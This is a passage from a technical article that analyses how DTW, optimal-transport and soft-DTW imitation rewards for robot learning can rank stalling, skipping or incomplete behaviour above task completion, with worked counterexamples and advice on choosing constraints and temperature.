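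An agent that skips a step and notices gains little by going back. The sequence A, C, B, C, D contains the whole demonstration A, B, C, D in order, with one stray frame, but its DTW distance is 1, the same as if the agent had never done B. If the agent spends two or more frames at C before going back, the distance is 2. Designers who want a robot to recover from mistakes should expect no help from a plain DTW reward here.

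### A reversed route on a grid

The reversed path mentioned earlier, which optimal transport rewards as highly as the correct one, comes from Counterexample 3.1 of Huey and colleagues. The demonstration moves several cells per time step, and the agent moves more slowly. The agent goes clockwise on the correct route and counter-clockwise on the reversed one. DTW uses the same alignment for both routes, so mismatches with the demonstration lower the reversed route's reward.

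A small example, again worked out from the definitions, uses the eight cells around the edge of a three-by-three grid. The demonstration shows the four corners in clockwise order and then the starting corner again, and the agent has nine frames, enough for one lap. The clockwise lap has a DTW cost of 4, one for each cell between corners, and the counter-clockwise lap has a DTW cost of 12. Under optimal transport, both laps have the same cost. An agent that never leaves the starting corner has a DTW cost of 8, so it gets a higher reward than one that completes the lap in reverse. That ranking may be right for a task in which order is essential.

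The problem also appears outside toy grids. In a Meta-World example from Huey and colleagues, optimal transport matches later agent frames to earlier parts of the demonstration.

Both this example and the four-letter one assume that a state looks the same whatever came before it, but in many tasks earlier steps change how later states look. If a robot puts the lid on a box before the contents, the camera records a closed, empty box. That state appears nowhere in the demonstration, so optimal transport penalizes it too. Its insensitivity to order matters most for movements that leave the scene unchanged, such as passing through a series of positions or pressing buttons that spring back.

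### When order should not matter

A penalty for reordering is useful only if the task requires the demonstrated order. Huey and colleagues limit their argument to problems in which following the whole sequence in order is critical, such as assembly. An earlier poster by Wang, Huey and colleagues, *Time Your Rewards*, also refers to "certain tasks" that need a specific order. In other tasks the demonstrated order is incidental, and the reward should not penalize a different one.

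Suppose a robot has to put a red cup and a blue cup into a box, and the demonstrator happens to start with the red one. The video shows an empty box for one frame, the red cup alone for five frames and both cups for one frame. Frames with different contents are at distance 1. A robot that starts with the blue cup but otherwise keeps the same pace has a total distance of 5, because none of its frames matches the five that show the red cup alone. A robot that puts in the red cup and then stops has a total distance of only 1, from the final frame, so it gets a higher reward than the robot that finished the job.

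Switching to optimal transport would not solve this. It does not penalize an agent for visiting the demonstrated states in another order, but a box with only the blue cup in it is not one of those states. Optimal transport also gives the unfinished job the smaller penalty.

One remedy is to record both orders and compare the agent with whichever demonstration it matches best. *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* chooses the closest of its ten demonstrations when it computes an optimal transport reward, and the same rule would work with DTW. But three interchangeable steps would need 6 recordings to cover every order, and five would need 120. Another remedy is a frame distance that counts the cups in the box and ignores their colour. Both orders would then have a cost of zero, but so would putting in two red cups.

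Both remedies require the designer to know which steps can be done in a different order. A single video doesn't show this, because it contains only one order that worked.

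## Limiting how far time may be stretched

The obvious remedy for stalling is to limit how many agent frames can be matched to one demonstration frame. Such a limit can also penalise an agent that is merely slow, and some limits reduce the penalty for another exploit.

### Changing the allowed steps

A step (a,b) moves the alignment forward by a agent frames and b demonstration frames. Standard DTW allows the steps (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A common replacement is the set (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1). Every step then moves forward in both sequences, so the alignment must advance by at least one demonstration frame for every two agent frames. If an agent stands still for 40 frames, those frames must be matched to at least about 20 demonstration frames, and the mismatches lower its reward.

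However, frames can now go unpaired. Suppose a demonstration shows states A, B, C, D and E for one frame each, with a distance of 1 between any two different states. An agent goes through A, B, D and E. Standard DTW has to pair C with one of the agent's frames, which adds 1 to the total distance. The new step set allows a (1,2) step from B to D that passes over C, so the total distance is 0 and the agent gets a perfect score without visiting C.

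Two neighbouring demonstration frames can't both go unpaired, so at least half the frames in any segment (rounded down) must be paired. Events that fill a single frame, such as a latch closing, are at the greatest risk of being skipped, and a sped-up video contains more of them.

The (2,1) step has the same effect on the agent's side. If the demonstration is A, B, C and the agent's frames are A, X, B, Y, C, two (2,1) steps skip X and Y, whatever they show. An unpaired agent frame has no distances to add up, so its reward is 0, the highest possible DTW reward. An agent that uses the full factor of two can therefore do anything on every second frame without penalty.

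Sakoe and Chiba's slope constraint also limits stretching but still counts the cells that the alignment passes over. In the rule that Sakoe and Chiba give, a path that has taken m steps in a row along one sequence alone must take at least n diagonal steps before it does so again. The ratio P = n/m sets how strict the rule is, and the largest possible stretch is 1 + 1/P. With P = 1, the limit is again a factor of two, and the recursion is:

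D(t,j) = min{ D(t−1,j−2) + 2d(t,j−1) + d(t,j), D(t−1,j−1) + 2d(t,j), D(t−2,j−1) + 2d(t−1,j) + d(t,j) }

The first option moves one agent frame and two demonstration frames, like a (1,2) step, but also counts the distance to the demonstration frame in between. In the five-state example, C pairs with the agent's B frame and the omission adds 1 to the total distance, as in standard DTW.

The two rules also differ when the video is faster than the agent, as in the corridor from the previous section when the whole side trip appears as one frame at the switch. One agent goes to the switch. The other walks past and spends its six spare steps standing still, one at each of cells 0 to 5. The costs follow from the definitions, with each cell of the path counted once:

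| Rule | Goes to the switch | Walks past |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DTW | 4 | 3 |
| Steps (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) | 2 | 0 |
| Slope constraint, P = 1 | 6 | 3 |

Standard DTW already scores the wrong agent better than the correct one by 1. The new alignment steps widen the gap to 2 because they allow the switch frame to go unpaired. The slope constraint restores the penalty for missing the switch but widens the gap to 3. The side trip takes the correct agent six steps but only two in the video, so matching them requires stretching the video by a factor of three. The constraint doesn't allow this, so some of the correct agent's frames are paired with the wrong part of the video.

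A designer can't tell from a setting's name which kind of rule a library uses. The page for the R package dtw on CRAN, the archive of R software, uses "step patterns", "slope constraints" and "local constraints" for the same setting. The five-state example offers a quick way to check. If omitting C adds no penalty, the rule lets frames go unpaired.

### When no alignment exists

A limit on stretching can also exclude every alignment if it is lower than the average stretch required. In the sped-up demonstrations of Huey and colleagues, a 125-frame recording keeps its first 25 frames and is shortened to between 35 and 45 frames in total, so an agent that acts for 125 frames needs an average stretch of about 2.8 to 3.6.

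With a limit of two, 45 demonstration frames can cover at most 89 agent frames. That is too few for any path to reach the last cell, so the alignment cost is infinite for every behaviour, including a perfect one. The humanoid demonstrations fall even shorter, since their 10 frames can cover only 19 of the 120 steps in a full episode.

The effect of an infinite cost depends on how the code handles it. DTW rewards are never positive, so a program that replaces an infinite cost with 0 gives the episode the best possible score. If episodes can end early, only the short ones have a finite cost, so in a task where a fall ends the episode, falling early would be the only way to avoid the infinite penalty.

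Loosening the limit until an alignment exists does not solve the problem, because the agent needs far more than the average stretch in some places and none in others. Suppose each demonstration frame may pair with up to four agent frames, which corresponds to P = 1/3. An agent moving at the original speed matches the first 25 demonstration frames one to one, then needs 100 frames for the sped-up part. If the demonstration shows that part in 20 frames, those can pair with only 80 agent frames. The other 20 agent frames have to pair with earlier demonstration frames, which shifts the whole alignment. If the sped-up part has 10 frames, 60 agent frames are left over.

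Repeating every video frame three times would make the total lengths similar, but the unaltered first fifth would then be three times too slow, which also exceeds a limit of two. The limit must be as large as the greatest local speed-up, here five to ten, to fit the correct agent everywhere. An agent could then pause for five to ten frames on every demonstration frame, including those in the part that needed no stretching.

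A slope constraint works best when the designer knows that the agent and the demonstrator move at similar speeds throughout. This may be the case when a robot arm replays a recording of itself, but it isn't when the demonstration is a video with an unknown pace.

### Keeping the alignment near the diagonal

A window limits how far the alignment may drift overall, instead of how fast it may stretch at any point. The usual form, the Sakoe-Chiba window, allows steps t and j to be paired only if |t − j| ≤ r for some width r. Zhao and colleagues added one to prevent "pathological warping" when they aligned human demonstrations with each other, a setting where nobody was changing a trajectory to exploit the alignment.

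A window makes the reward penalize a stall more the longer it lasts. Once the agent has waited long enough to reach the edge of the window, each further frame has to pair with a later demonstration frame. On the line with three demonstration frames, stopping halfway had an alignment cost of 11 and finishing had a cost of 12. A narrow window around the stretched diagonal lets each agent frame pair only with the demonstration frame whose relative position in time is closest to its own. This raises the cost of stopping to 21 and leaves the cost of finishing at 12. Some of the added penalty also falls before the last frame, so discounting removes less of it.

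The same mechanism penalises an agent that is late for good reasons. Suppose a demonstrator walks from cell 0 to cell 10 at one cell per frame and stays there for ten more frames, which makes 21 frames in all. One agent starts ten steps late and arrives on its last frame. Another keeps the demonstrator's pace but stops for good at cell 7. These costs follow from the definitions:

| Window | Starts late, finishes | Stops at cell 7 |
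|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36 |
| r = 7 | 30 | 36 |
| r = 5 | 50 | 36 |

With a width of 5, the agent that never arrives gets a higher reward than the late agent. The order reverses only at a width of 7 or more. To choose that width, the designer would have to know in advance roughly how late a good agent can be.

When the sequences differ in length, a window around the line t = j must be at least as wide as the difference, or it excludes the last cell. For 125 agent frames and 45 demonstration frames, the width must be at least 80, which already lets the first demonstration frame pair with any of the first 81 agent frames. The window can instead follow a straight line from the first cell to the last, but this assumes that the agent is slower or faster than the demonstrator by the same factor throughout.

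The sped-up videos break that assumption too. With 45 demonstration frames and 125 agent frames, the stretched diagonal pairs agent frame 25 with demonstration frame 9. But an agent that copies the unaltered first fifth at its original speed will have reached demonstration frame 25 by then. This correct match is 16 frames off the diagonal, so a window of 5 frames excludes it.

### TemporalOT and equal time for every frame

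TemporalOT, Fu and colleagues' method based on optimal transport, also restricts matches to a time window. A mask allows agent frame i to match demonstration frame j only if j lies between i − k and i + k. Fu and colleagues chose a band along the diagonal because they assumed that the agent moves at about the expert's speed.

The published formula multiplies the distance of each match outside the band by zero. If implemented literally, it would let those matches add nothing to the total distance, so a designer should forbid them instead, for example by giving them a very large distance.

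Where speeds did match, TemporalOT had an average success rate of 61.1% over nine Meta-World tasks, against 35.5% for ordinary optimal transport with γ = 0.9. The gain also includes the effect of averaging frame distances over three consecutive pairs, which Fu and colleagues introduced at the same time.

In Huey and colleagues' Counterexample 3.3, the demonstration moves faster than the agent, covering several grid cells between frames while the agent moves one cell per step. One agent makes steady progress and completes the task. A slower agent spends two steps at each of the earlier subgoals and runs out of time, yet it gets the higher TemporalOT reward.

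Optimal transport gives every demonstration frame the same share of the agent's frames, and the mask keeps those shares in order. An agent therefore earns the highest reward by dividing its time equally among the demonstration frames, even if doing so leaves the task unfinished.

This example, derived from the definitions, separates the effect of the window from that of the equal shares. Agents move along a line of numbered cells. The demonstration has six frames, at cells 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and each agent has 12. A prompt agent moves one cell per step, reaches cell 7 on its eighth frame and stays there. A slow agent spends two steps on every cell and is at cell 5 when the episode ends. The TemporalOT row omits the method's smoothing term and gives each agent frame a weight of 1.

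| Matching | Prompt agent, finishes | Slow agent, doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|
| DTW, no window | 2 | 4 |
| DTW, window of one demonstration frame either side | 7 | 4 |
| TemporalOT | 20 | 6 |

DTW without a window ranks the agents correctly. A window of one frame on either side of the stretched diagonal reverses the order, and a window of two frames restores the correct order. Widening TemporalOT's mask does not help here. Both agents only move forward along a line, and for such sequences matching frames in order gives the lowest total cost. Optimal transport therefore gives the same costs without a mask, so the equal shares alone cause the error.

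In training, Huey and colleagues saw this with a Door-open video that moves quickly through everything after the arm latches onto the handle. The TemporalOT agent opened the door too slowly to finish in time. The version they tested was already looser than the original, since it used a stretched diagonal with a window of about a tenth of the demonstration's length.

They also found that a wide mask can let optimal transport match frames in the wrong order, so the designer has to choose a width that is neither too narrow nor too wide. DTW has only the problem of a window that is too narrow, because its alignment can't go back in time however wide the window is. The widest window gives standard DTW, with its incentive to stall.

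### Leaving an end open

The constraints described so far restrict which alignments are allowed. Some designers instead drop the rule that the ends of the two sequences must be matched to each other. The effect depends on which sequence's end they leave open.

If the agent's end is open, the alignment still covers the whole demonstration but may ignore agent frames at the beginning and end. AudioLabs, an audio research institute in Erlangen that publishes teaching notebooks on DTW, describes a version that uses this to find a short sequence inside a much longer one. An agent that hesitates at the start is no longer penalized for it, but a stalled agent is still penalized for every demonstration frame it never reached. However, the agent can now undo its work without penalty. A robot that opens a drawer as shown and then closes it gets a perfect score, because the alignment can stop at the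 open drawer.

Letting the alignment end before the demonstration's last frame is riskier, as the reward in *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* illustrates. Its penalty at each step is the smallest value in that step's row of the cumulative table, whichever demonstration frame that value belongs to.

If an agent starts in the same state as the demonstration and never moves, each of its frames pairs with the first demonstration frame at a distance of 0. Therefore D(t,1) = 0 at every step, the minimum is 0, and the agent is never penalised. No behaviour can score better on this part of the reward. The paper doesn't mention this case, but it follows from the definition.

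An agent that moves imperfectly is penalized by much more than its total distance. D is a running total, and its smallest value in each row never falls from one step to the next. The program subtracts that running total at every step, so it counts an early mistake again at each later step. If an agent slips by 0.1 at step 10 of a 100-step episode and is otherwise perfect, it loses 0.1 on each of the last 91 steps, or 9.1 in all before discounting, whereas ordinary DTW would count the 0.1 once.

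Standing still is less attractive in the paper's setting, partly because the state includes the positions and velocities of all the animals. If the target moves while the pursuer waits, the state drifts away from the first demonstration frame and the reward falls.

Second, a pursuer earns +1 for touching the target, and in most of the simulations any animal that leaves the arena incurs a penalty of −10. The weight α on the DTW penalty is 10, 1 or 0.5, depending on the species and the stage of training. At α = 10, the penalties for the slip in the example would total 91, far more than the reward for a touch. A touch also ends the episode and stops the repeated penalties, which gives an agent that has already strayed another reason to reach the target. Leaving the arena ends the episode too, so an agent with a large running total and many steps left could lose less by leaving, even with the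 −10 penalty, than by staying.

The trained pursuers did not simply stand still. In the artificial chase, they touched the target in almost every run. The simulated newts made contact less often under the DTW reward, though their paths resembled the recorded ones more closely. Real newts often pause, so the simulated ones should sometimes pause too. These results are weak evidence about the DTW term alone, because every agent was also rewarded for touching the target. In the tests with flies, newts and silkmoths, the program also chose half of all actions at random, which would keep any agent from standing still for long.

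### Weights and normalisation

The remaining choices concern how the program scores an alignment after finding it. Many libraries can divide the total distance by the number of cells in the path to get an average distance per pairing. This makes recordings of different lengths comparable, but it also lets an agent reduce a bad match's effect on the average by waiting.

Suppose an agent perfectly matches every frame of a 10-frame demonstration except one, where it misses a grasp at a cost of 1. Its path has 10 cells, so its average cost is 0.1. If it then waits for 90 more frames in a pose that matches the last demonstration frame, its path has 100 cells and the average falls to 0.01, even though it never corrected the missed grasp.

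An agent can exploit division by path length only if it can make the path longer. A warping path has at least as many cells as the longer sequence has frames, and fewer than the two sequences have combined. With 120 agent frames and 10 demonstration frames, the path can have only 120 to 129 cells, so the agent has little to gain when every episode has the same length. The risk arises when the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends. Dividing by the number of demonstration frames instead, as normalised DTW does in navigation, avoids the problem because the agent can't change that number.

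Sakoe and Chiba's double weight on diagonal steps is another way to solve the problem when the episode length is fixed. With this weighting, the weights along every complete path add up to T + N, the number Sakoe and Chiba divide by. *Dynamic Programming Variations in Automatic Speech Recognition* calls the weight on a diagonal step K. K = 2 gives the best of Sakoe and Chiba's algorithms, and K = 1 gives the plain recursion.

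When no frames match exactly, K affects the penalty for pausing. Suppose both sequences have 100 frames and every pairing along the path has a distance of 0.01. An agent that keeps pace with the demonstration has a path of 100 cells. Another agent pauses for 50 frames and later jumps ahead, so that one of its frames pairs with 51 demonstration frames, and its path has 150 cells. With K = 1, their total weighted distances are 1.0 and 1.5. With K = 2, both totals are 2.0 before the division. Setting K = 1 therefore mildly penalizes uneven timing, which discourages stalling but also penalizes legitimate pauses.

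The effect of allowing warping also depends on the length of the recordings. In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) aimed to score robot models without running them. The score measures how often two recordings that a model represents as similar, based on an image and an instruction, also have similar arm movements. To determine which movements count as similar, they used either DTW or a lockstep distance, which pairs frames by time index, and compared the two. They used K = 2, no window and no division by path length.

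Averaged over 12 models, switching from lockstep to DTW raised this score by 1.2% for movements of 7 steps (about half a second at 15 steps per second) and by 34.1% for movements of 220 steps (about 15 seconds). Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to speed varying more within longer recordings. A window or slope limit that looks harmless on short clips may therefore be too tight for whole episodes.

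The higher score did not make the measure better at predicting which models succeed at tasks. At 220 steps, its correlation with success was 0.610 with DTW and 0.617 without it. The comparison also used finished recordings, so it shows how much speed varies between real robot movements, but not what an agent would do if trained to reduce the distance.

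## Choosing the soft-DTW temperature

Windows and slope constraints rule out some alignments, whereas soft-DTW lets every alignment affect the score, with low-cost alignments counting most. The smoothing temperature β sets how fast an alignment's influence falls as its cost rises. If β is too high, an agent can raise its reward by having many alignments of similar cost instead of one good one.

Cuturi and Blondel (2017) wanted a version of DTW with smooth gradients, so they proposed soft-DTW as a loss function for models that output time series. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't differentiate the reward, so a designer of an imitation reward needs a different reason to use soft-DTW.

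### Combining all the alignments

Soft-DTW replaces the lowest alignment cost with a smooth approximation to it:

soft-DTW = −β log Σ exp( −cost(A)/β ), summed over all alignments A

Most papers and software libraries write γ for β. A program can compute this value with the DTW recursion by replacing the minimum with a soft minimum:

D(t,j) = d(t,j) + softmin{ D(t−1,j), D(t,j−1), D(t−1,j−1) }

softmin{a, b, c} = −β log( exp(−a/β) + exp(−b/β) + exp(−c/β) )

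The amount of computation still grows only with T times N. At small β, the exponentials can round to zero. For example, a cost of 1 at β = 0.001 gives exp(−1000). Cuturi and Blondel therefore recommend the standard trick of factoring out the largest term before taking the logarithm.

As β approaches zero, only the cheapest alignment counts and the result approaches the DTW distance. As β grows, the alignments approach equal weight and the value falls without limit, eventually below zero. The drawer example from the start shows both effects. It has 25 possible alignments, and these values follow from the definition:

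| Episode | DTW | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer | 0.50 | 0.48 | −1.85 |
| Stops at the handle | 0.80 | 0.74 | −1.67 |

Lower is better, so all three columns rank the episodes correctly, but the gap between success and failure shrinks from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.18.

A program can give each agent frame its own reward by using the expected alignment, a table that lists, for every pair of frames, the total weight of the alignments that pass through that pair. In the successful drawer episode at β = 0.1, agent frame 3 has a weight of 0.99 with the demonstration frame where the hand is on the handle and 0.12 with the one where the hand is in front of the drawer. (The weights can add up to more than 1 because one alignment may pair a frame with several others.) DTW would give these two pairs weights of 1 and 0. Frame 3's reward is the negative sum of its weighted distances,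 which is −0.32 with soft-DTW and −0.30 with DTW.

### When the policy's output can be differentiated

Smooth gradients help directly when a program can calculate how a small change in the policy would change the scored sequence. Plain DTW has a gradient almost everywhere, but Cuturi and Blondel point out that this gradient jumps whenever the optimal alignment changes, which is likely to hamper gradient descent. Soft-DTW's gradient with respect to the cost matrix is the expected alignment, which changes smoothly.

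*From Noise to Control* (2026) uses soft-DTW for this reason in a loss that compares the behaviour of generated trajectories. In *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (2024), Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues used it to train a policy that plans a robot's path by solving a differential equation. The solver is differentiable, so training can pass the error between the planned and demonstrated paths back to the policy's parameters. They chose DTW because the paths can differ in length and they usually care more about spatial accuracy than speed.

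*SURE* adds a soft-DTW loss to the frame-by-frame action loss for a pretrained policy that predicts chunks of 8 or 25 actions. On its main benchmark, it sums the actions in each chunk into a path and compares the predicted path with the demonstrated one. Because this comparison tolerates differences in timing, an endpoint loss also penalises the policy if the paths end in different places.

In an ablation on one set of simulated tasks, removing the soft-DTW loss lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 97.4%. The ablation used a single seed and didn't compare temperatures. The loss was also supervised on known actions, so the policy couldn't collect reward by stalling through a long episode.

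The choice of β matters even with gradients, because a high β makes the optimisation easier but makes the objective less like plain DTW. Cuturi and Blondel computed averages of time series on 79 datasets and measured how well each average fitted its data under plain DTW. Starting from a random guess, soft-DTW beat DBA, an established averaging method, on 41% of the datasets at β = 1 and on all of them at β = 0.01. But on a heartbeat dataset they plotted, the average at β = 0.01 had a kink that appeared in none of the recordings, while the average at β = 1 matched them closely.

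*SURE* starts the temperature β at 0.1 and lowers it during training, to 0.005 on one benchmark and to 0.001 on another and on real robots.

### When the reward is only a score

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't differentiate the environment and uses only the reward's value, so the jumps in DTW's gradient don't matter. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics*, for example, uses a plain DTW penalty directly in its reward.

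Some methods also use soft-DTW in rewards that they don't differentiate. *AP-GRPO* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reconstruct what patients with impaired speech meant to say. For each recording, the model proposes 32 texts, and soft-DTW measures how well the sounds of each text fit the unclear parts of the recording. Training then favours the texts that score above the group's average. The reward has a separate term for how many of the clearly audible words each text keeps, so it doesn't rely on alignment alone to catch omissions. Wang and colleagues used soft-DTW, with a cumulative bonus, to reward an agent for following a video.

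In these settings, softness changes how abruptly scores respond to small differences between trajectories. When the lowest-cost alignment changes, the total DTW cost doesn't jump, but the share assigned to each frame can. Suppose the third frame of the successful drawer episode looked less and less like the demonstration frame of the hand on the handle, so that the distance between them rose from 0.3. At 0.8, a different alignment becomes the lowest-cost one. The total cost is 1.0 on both sides of the switch, but the reward for frame 3 jumps from −0.8 to −0.2 and the reward for frame 4 falls from −0.1 to −0.7. Noise in the vision model could cause the same jump between two nearly identical episodes.

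The expected alignment changes gradually. At β = 0.1, counting only these two alignments, the weight of the first would fall from 88% to 12% as the distance rose from 0.6 to 1.0.

### Reward for having many alignments

Because soft-DTW sums over alignments, its value falls when there are more of them, even if none is better than before. Blondel, Mensch and Vert (2020), in *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series*, summarise the known bounds:

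DTW − β log(number of alignments) ≤ soft-DTW ≤ DTW

The number of alignments is a Delannoy number, the number of paths across a grid using single steps along either axis or diagonally. For 125 agent frames and 125 demonstration frames, its natural logarithm is about 216, so soft-DTW can be as much as 216β below the DTW cost. If the average distance along the best alignment is 0.05, the DTW cost is about 6, and the possible reduction at β = 1 is about 35 times that cost.

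Zhang and colleagues divide soft-DTW by the combined length of the two sequences. This limits the reduction to about 0.88β, but it shrinks the distances by the same factor, so β still has to be small relative to them.

Soft-DTW reduces the cost by an amount that depends on what the agent does, so it can change the ranking of behaviours, which a constant reduction would not. Suppose the demonstration contains a pause of four identical frames. An agent that holds still for four matching frames can align with the pause in 63 ways, all at zero cost. If it holds still for eight frames, there are 575 ways. Plain DTW gives both agents a cost of zero, but soft-DTW makes the cost of the longer pause lower than that of the shorter one by β log(575/63), or about 2.2β.

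In an episode of fixed length, this can reverse the ranking of finishing and stalling. Imagine a demonstrator who stands in front of a door for four frames and is through it in the fifth. The agent has nine frames, and the distance between the two states is 1. These costs and those in the examples that follow are derived from the definitions, not reported by the papers:

| Agent's behaviour | DTW | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
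|---|---|---|---|
| Waits 4 frames, then goes through | 0 | −0.41 | −2.33 |
| Waits 8 frames, then goes through | 0 | −0.64 | −3.35 |
| Never goes through | 1 | 0.28 | −2.67 |

At both temperatures, the agent that waits until the last moment scores best. At β = 0.5, the agent that never goes through also scores better than the one that goes through promptly. This happens only when β exceeds about 0.34, roughly a third of the distance between the two states. Soft-DTW can therefore reward stalling even where plain DTW would penalise it.

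Using the expected alignment to reward each frame removes part of this incentive. The frame rewards then add up to minus the average alignment cost, which Blondel and colleagues call sharp soft-DTW. This cost can't be negative, and having more zero-cost alignments doesn't by itself lower it. At β = 0.5, the costs in the table become 0.50 for going through promptly, 0.31 for waiting until the last frame and 1.10 for never going through. Going through promptly now earns more reward than never going through, but waiting until the last frame still earns the most.

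### A smaller movement can beat an exact copy

Soft-DTW can also favour a movement that is smaller than the demonstrated one. Suppose the demonstration has two frames, at positions 0 and 1, and the frame distance is the squared difference in position. One agent copies the demonstration exactly, and another moves only from 0.2 to 0.8. At β = 1, the smaller movement has a lower soft-DTW cost (−0.640) than the exact copy (−0.551).

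Soft-DTW counts the alignment that pairs each agent frame with its own demonstration frame and also the two alignments that add a mismatched pair. Moving both agent positions towards the middle slightly increases the distance within the correct pairs but greatly reduces it within the mismatched ones. Blondel and colleagues proved more generally that, with squared Euclidean distance and any β above zero, an exact copy of the demonstration never has the lowest possible soft-DTW cost.

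The size of the effect depends strongly on β. If the agent pulls both ends inwards by the same amount, the amount that gives the lowest cost is:

| β | Best inward shift at each end |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.23 |

At β = 1, the best movement covers only about 60% of the demonstrated distance, so a robot trained with this reward might not lift an object high enough or open a drawer fully. At β = 0.1, this distortion almost vanishes.

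Cosine distance between image features can create the same incentive, because it equals half the squared Euclidean distance between feature vectors of length 1. If the features of two demonstration frames are at right angles, turning the agent's two matching feature vectors 15 degrees towards each other lowers the cost at β = 1 from −0.551 to −0.601. An agent can exploit this only if some reachable camera image has those intermediate features.

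Rewarding frames through the expected alignment doesn't solve this problem. In the two-frame example, the smaller movement has a lower average cost (0.409) than the exact copy (0.424). Blondel and colleagues report that sharp soft-DTW has the same flaw in general.

### Subtracting the self-comparisons

Blondel and colleagues propose a correction called the soft-DTW divergence, which *SURE* also uses. It compares the agent with the demonstration, then subtracts half of each sequence's comparison with itself:

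divergence(x, y) = soft-DTW(x, y) − ½ soft-DTW(x, x) − ½ soft-DTW(y, y)

An exact copy now always has a divergence of zero. In the two-frame example at β = 1, the smaller movement has a divergence of about 0.072, so the copy scores better again.

The self-comparison also penalizes an agent for standing still. If all the frames in a sequence are identical, every alignment of the sequence with itself has zero cost, so its soft-DTW value is as negative as it can be. Subtracting half of this value adds a penalty, which is about 108β for a frozen sequence of 125 frames. In the pause example, holding still for eight frames instead of four now adds a penalty of 1.1β instead of bringing a gain of 2.2β.

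That penalty also applies to an agent with a good reason to stay still. In the door example at β = 0.5, the divergence is 1.38 for going through promptly, 0.55 for waiting until the last frame and 1.57 for never going through. The correction ranks never going through last, but it still ranks waiting above going through promptly. The agent that goes through promptly spends five frames in a final state that the demonstration shows only once, and the divergence penalises this difference in timing.

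Blondel and colleagues proved that the divergence is non-negative for two frame distances, one of them the absolute difference between single numbers. For squared Euclidean distance, they proved only that an exact copy is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and conjectured non-negativity from numerical tests. *Soft-MSM* (2026) describes the divergence as non-negative, which is broader than what they proved.

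The evidence that the correction helps in practice comes from classification. Blondel and colleagues tested it on 84 datasets of labelled time series, none of which came from an agent trying to lower its score. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the divergence's accuracy was higher than soft-DTW's or within 1% of it on 87% of the datasets, while soft-DTW's accuracy was higher than the divergence's or within 1% of it on only 53%.

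The demonstration's self-comparison is the same for every episode, so a designer with one video can leave it out of the reward without changing the ranking of episodes. The agent's self-comparison requires another table, with T rows and T columns. It also produces only one number per episode, so the designer has to decide how to divide it among the frames.

### Setting β

β has no meaning apart from the frame distances. Multiplying every distance by ten and β by ten multiplies soft-DTW by ten and leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. A value that works with cosine distances therefore won't carry over to distances between joint positions. Even the definition of squared distance matters, because Blondel and colleagues include a factor of ½ that other authors omit.

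Software defaults are no guide either. In Python, tslearn's *soft_dtw* uses β = 1 with squared distances, while the R function *sdtw* uses 0.01. tslearn's *gamma_soft_dtw* calculates a value from the median distance in a dataset. But the median over a whole video mostly reflects distances between frames from different stages of the task, and a reward may depend on a much smaller distance, such as that between a frame of a gripper holding a block and one of the same gripper empty.

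Blondel and colleagues chose β by cross-validation, trying powers of ten from 0.0001 to 10,000 and keeping the value that gave the best classification of held-out recordings. A designer with a single video has no labelled classes, but can similarly test values of β on trajectories whose correct ranking is obvious, such as one that completes the task, one that stalls and one that skips a step.

The bounds then give a safe starting value. Suppose plain DTW ranks the good trajectory above the bad one by a gap of Δ. Soft-DTW can lower the bad trajectory's cost by at most β times the logarithm of its number of alignments, so the ranking can't reverse if:

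β < Δ / log(number of alignments)

The same limit protects the undiscounted total of frame rewards based on the expected alignment, because the average alignment cost is never more than β log(number of alignments) above the DTW cost. It doesn't protect the discounted sum, which also depends on when each penalty falls. For sequence lengths from the experiments discussed earlier, the limit works out as:

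| Agent frames | Demonstration frames | Log of the number of alignments | Safe β for a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | 216 | 0.0046 |
| 125 | 45 | 118 | 0.0085 |
| 120 | 10 | 36 | 0.027 |

The gap is often smaller than 1. In the earlier grasping example, the total cost for an agent that carried the block was only 0.3 lower than for one that closed its gripper beside the block and moved on without it. With 45 frames on each side, the logarithm is about 75 and the safe limit is 0.004. The R function's default is 2.5 times that limit, and tslearn's is 250 times.

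This limit is conservative because it assumes that every alignment of the bad trajectory has the same total distance as the best one. In the door example, the limit for ranking a prompt finish above never going through the door is about 0.12, but the ranking holds up to 0.34. A designer can therefore start at the limit and raise β in steps, recomputing the ranking each time with the same discounting and episode length as in training. Lowering β below the limit brings the reward closer to plain DTW, including any incentive plain DTW creates to stall or skip.

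The temperature β also has a practical minimum. Softness is meant to stop small errors in the frame distances from deciding which alignment gets the credit, but if β is much smaller than those errors, the expected alignment is almost the same as the single alignment with the lowest total distance. The designer can estimate the errors by comparing images of the same state taken at different moments. If the errors are larger than the highest β that keeps the ranking correct, a better vision model or averaging over neighbouring frames would help more than raising β.

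Lowering β during training, as *SURE* does, complicates reinforcement learning because each change to β changes the reward. Algorithms that learn from stored episodes would then mix rewards computed at different temperatures. To avoid this, the program would need to keep the cost matrices and recompute the old rewards after each change.

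## Paying for progress and for ordered coverage

All the alignment rewards so far penalise mismatch, so a stalled agent can keep its penalty low by staying in a state that matches. Another approach is to reward the agent for progressing through the demonstration. In *Time Your Rewards*, Wang and colleagues added a cumulative bonus to soft-DTW, based on the agent's progress at time t. They say the bonus reduces reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing the task. They also describe adding it to plain DTW.

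The poster describes the bonus only in words and lists a theoretical analysis of reward hacking as future work. A simple version of the bonus is enough to show what such a bonus changes. The worked examples in this section follow from the definitions and are not reported results.

### A bonus at every step

Suppose the program finds the DTW alignment as usual, then gives each agent frame a bonus of b times the index of the demonstration frame it is aligned with, counting from 0. If an agent frame is aligned with several demonstration frames, the bonus uses the highest index.

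In the line example, the demonstration shows positions 0, 5 and 10. The agent that walks to 10 has five frames paired with the middle demonstration frame and three with the last, so its bonus is 11b. The best stall waits at 5 and steps to 6 on the last frame. It has seven frames paired with the middle demonstration frame and one with the last, for a bonus of 9b. The totals are:

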